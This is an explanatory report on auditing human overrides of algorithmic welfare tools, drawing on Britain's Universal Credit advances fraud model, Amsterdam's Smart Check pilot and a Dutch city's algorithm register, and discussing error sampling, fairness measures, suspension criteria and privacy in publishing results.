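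If the software saves every version of the answers, auditors can look for input adjustment. Suppose applicants qualify with a score of 60, and officers' edits moved 35 people from just below 60 to just above it and two people the other way. The imbalance could come from input adjustment or from honest corrections, because people who narrowly miss a benefit have the strongest reason to send in a missing document. The auditors should therefore compare the edited answers with the documents. They will still miss an officer who knows the threshold and enters a helpful answer the first time. That would show up only as an unusual number of scores on the qualifying side, as it did in Colombia, and only if many officers were doing it.

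### Acting on the results

Retraining makes sense when re-review shows that one officer misses errors that colleagues catch when they have similar cases and enough time. If most officers miss the same error, the agency should look at its software, guidance and caseloads first. If the tool misapplies a rule, developers should correct the tool. Because that helps only future applicants, the agency should also use the saved answers to find and reopen every past case with the same fault.

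Sometimes an audit finds errors with no common cause. The agency can correct the 15 wrong refusals in the sample straight away, but about 105 more probably remain among the 700 files that nobody re-reviewed. At half an hour each, checking those files would take one person 350 hours, or ten weeks. That is little work compared with the harm of leaving about 105 people without a benefit they qualify for.

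An agency should suspend a tool if its errors do serious harm, officers aren't catching enough of them and nobody can fix it quickly. A tool that is wrong in 30 per cent of its recommended refusals would be hard to defend. But officers would then decide cases without the tool, so the agency also needs to know how accurate their unaided decisions are. Before the audit, the agency should decide what error rate would trigger a suspension, because officials who already know the result will be tempted to call it acceptable.

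Someone outside the agency should check how it classifies errors. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), an audit of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, repeats an objection the auditor has made since 2018–19. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit, the department sometimes records this as the claimant's error even though its own records show the income. The auditor thinks these are official errors. The department estimated that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to consider such income. An agency that audits its overrides could shift blame in the same way among its officers, its software and its applicants.

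### Britain's model for advance payments

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a statistical model to score these requests for fraud risk, and an officer then approves or refuses the high-risk ones. A high score leads to a check rather than a refusal, so an officer who approves a high-risk request has not strictly overridden the model.

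DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, describes two good safeguards. The department doesn't tell officers the risk score or that the model sent them the request, so they have no score to defer to. It also mixes in a random sample of low-risk requests, and officers' decisions on these give some idea of what the model misses.

The assessment compares groups by how often the model referred people and how often officers refused those referrals. A figure of 2 means a group's rate was twice the comparison group's.

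| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

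People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more reliable and still troubling, because the model referred them nearly three times as often but officers were much less likely to refuse them. Once referred, non-UK nationals were refused at about the same rate as UK nationals, but because the model referred them so much more often, they were more than twice as likely to be checked and then approved. The median delay for people whom officers approved was one day, but this doesn't show how long the longest delays were.

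The department found "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It treated a result as good when a group's referral and refusal rates were both higher, or both lower, than the comparison group's. That test relies on the officers being right, because the department counts a referral as correct whenever an officer refuses the request.

Suppose the model refers 100 people from each of two groups, and 20 in each group are fraudsters. Officers refuse all the fraudsters in both groups, but in the second group they also refuse 16 honest people who can't produce a document in time. The refusal rate for the second group is 1.8 times as high, and under the department's method this difference, which comes from the officers' bias, would count as evidence that the model was better at finding fraud in that group.

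The same problem affects the claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection, since officers decide what counts as fraud in both samples. The random sample is also described confusingly. The department is said to have combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but if half of the sample had been high-risk, the ratio could not have exceeded two without some reweighting. To test the officers' decisions, the department could ask other officers to decide a sample of approved and refused requests again, without seeing the first decision.

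The number of refusals is public, but calculating the share of referred requests that officers approved also requires the number of referrals. Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that officers had refused about 7,000 high-risk requests in three years, saving less than £5 million. Officers would have approved half of the referred requests if the model had referred 14,000, and nine in ten if it had referred 70,000. Schofield also said that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances.

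DWP has plenty of experience with such checks elsewhere. The National Audit Office reports that the benefits DWP sampled account for 91 per cent of its benefit spending, and that DWP estimated £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments through official error in 2025–26. But a sample of payments excludes people who were wrongly refused one, so an audit of refusals needs a separate sample.

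The department is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that found payment errors in only 21 per cent of reviews. The trial would be a good opportunity for a second officer to decide some of the cases blind.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its officers' judgement more directly than DWP did. Its staff check new welfare applications for mistakes and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city built a statistical model, Smart Check, to take over the initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of them.

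According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of the cases in this data were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of benefit recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could have learned the habits of the people who applied it.

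Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures from the city's figures, and these gave conflicting results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
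| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. When groups really differ in how often they need investigating, a model generally can't equalise all four. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to share the burden of needless investigations evenly. An agency auditing its overrides faces the same choice and should make it before seeing the results, so that it can't pick whichever measure looks best.

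The city also compared the model with its staff and found that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall. Staff were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, but appeared less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. This comparison is much better evidence about the human stage than DWP's assessment, because the city measured staff decisions separately instead of using them only to evaluate the model. However, if the experts knew the model had flagged the files they were checking, their reviews were not fully blind.

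The city then reweighted some training cases, which removed most of the bias against people with non-Western nationalities. It used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The bias partly reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot.

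The live pilot could show that the model fell short of expectations, but not whether staff would have done better with the same applications, because Smart Check had completely replaced their screening. It also couldn't show whether staff would have caught the model's mistakes, because no one was there to override it at that step. The city could have compared staff with the model by having staff screen a random fifth of applications the old way while the model scored the same applications without its scores being used. Another group, in which staff saw the model's flag and could overturn it, would have tested overrides as well.

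### What a public register shows

Outsiders rarely see an audit, but some governments publish registers that describe the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 systems in use. The study focused on Avola, a rules-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Eight people from the city, a municipal ombudsman's office and campaign groups took part, and six of them mapped how the tool was controlled.

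According to the register, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. A campaign group's legal adviser pointed out that this doesn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers who disagree with Avola may have to write a justification, and quality-assurance staff check whether the departure was warranted. A check limited to such departures, like a review of only the 200 overrides in the worked example, would catch caseworkers who wrongly disagree with Avola but miss those who wrongly follow it.

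The register states that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but gives no results. The city let the researchers read the fundamental-rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but the assessment did not track error rates. When asked how the city measured errors, its staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city may be right, since a well-built rules-based tool can be very accurate, but nobody can know that without counting the errors. The study itself included no caseworkers or welfare applicants, and it described ways people could lose benefits without showing that anyone had.

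Britain's register is no more informative about human decisions. In its entry for the advances tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP calls human intervention the "ultimate safeguard" but withholds the number of cases and does not give the rate at which officers approve referrals. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields in which the department had withheld information, which it said could help fraudsters. People can complain to the regulator about a refused freedom-of-information request, but they have no equivalent way to challenge what is withheld from the register.

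Outside pressure has led to more disclosure than the register did. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom-of-information law to obtain an internal analysis dated February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the department later promised Parliament that it would publish its bias analysis. The 2025 assessment followed.

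### Publication and privacy

An agency can publish the results of an audit without publishing the log. The public needs to know how many flags officers saw, how many they overturned in each direction, how many accepted flags the auditors re-reviewed and how many of those were wrong, along with the uncertainty in the results. DWP's worry about fraud is a reasonable ground for withholding the facts that raise a risk score, since fraudsters could avoid them, but a much weaker one for withholding the share of referrals that officers approve.

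Even totals can identify people. If a small office reports one override for an applicant with cerebral palsy, neighbours may work out who it was and how much care they receive. The agency can hide small counts, such as those below ten, as long as nobody can recover them by subtracting the other figures from the total. But this also hides what happens to small groups, who may be treated worst. The auditors should still see those figures and be free to say publicly that something is wrong.

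Privacy can also prevent an agency from testing for bias. DWP asks claimants optional questions about matters such as ethnicity, but too few of the people its model flagged had answered them, so age was the only legally protected characteristic it tested in 2025. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An agency could ask a random sample of applicants these questions after their decisions, explain that only the auditors will see what they say, and keep the answers out of the case file. Some people would still decline, but the agency would learn more than it does now.

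Officers have a claim to privacy too. Publishing each officer's override rate would invite newspapers to shame officers for differences that are often due to chance, and officers would respond by accepting more flags. Auditors can identify officers by code number and ask for a name only when re-review shows a serious problem. Applicants should still be able to get the reasons in their own case.

Amsterdam offers a useful model for researchers who need more than totals. The city could not legally give Lighthouse Reports applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the results for eight demographic groups. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An independent auditor with direct access could have checked both sets of results.

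Confidential scrutiny alone is less convincing than published figures. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, looked into possible discrimination by DWP's advances model and sought assurances from the department. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records the outcome as "no further action". That may have been the right conclusion, but it doesn't tell claimants how often officers wrongly refuse people like them.
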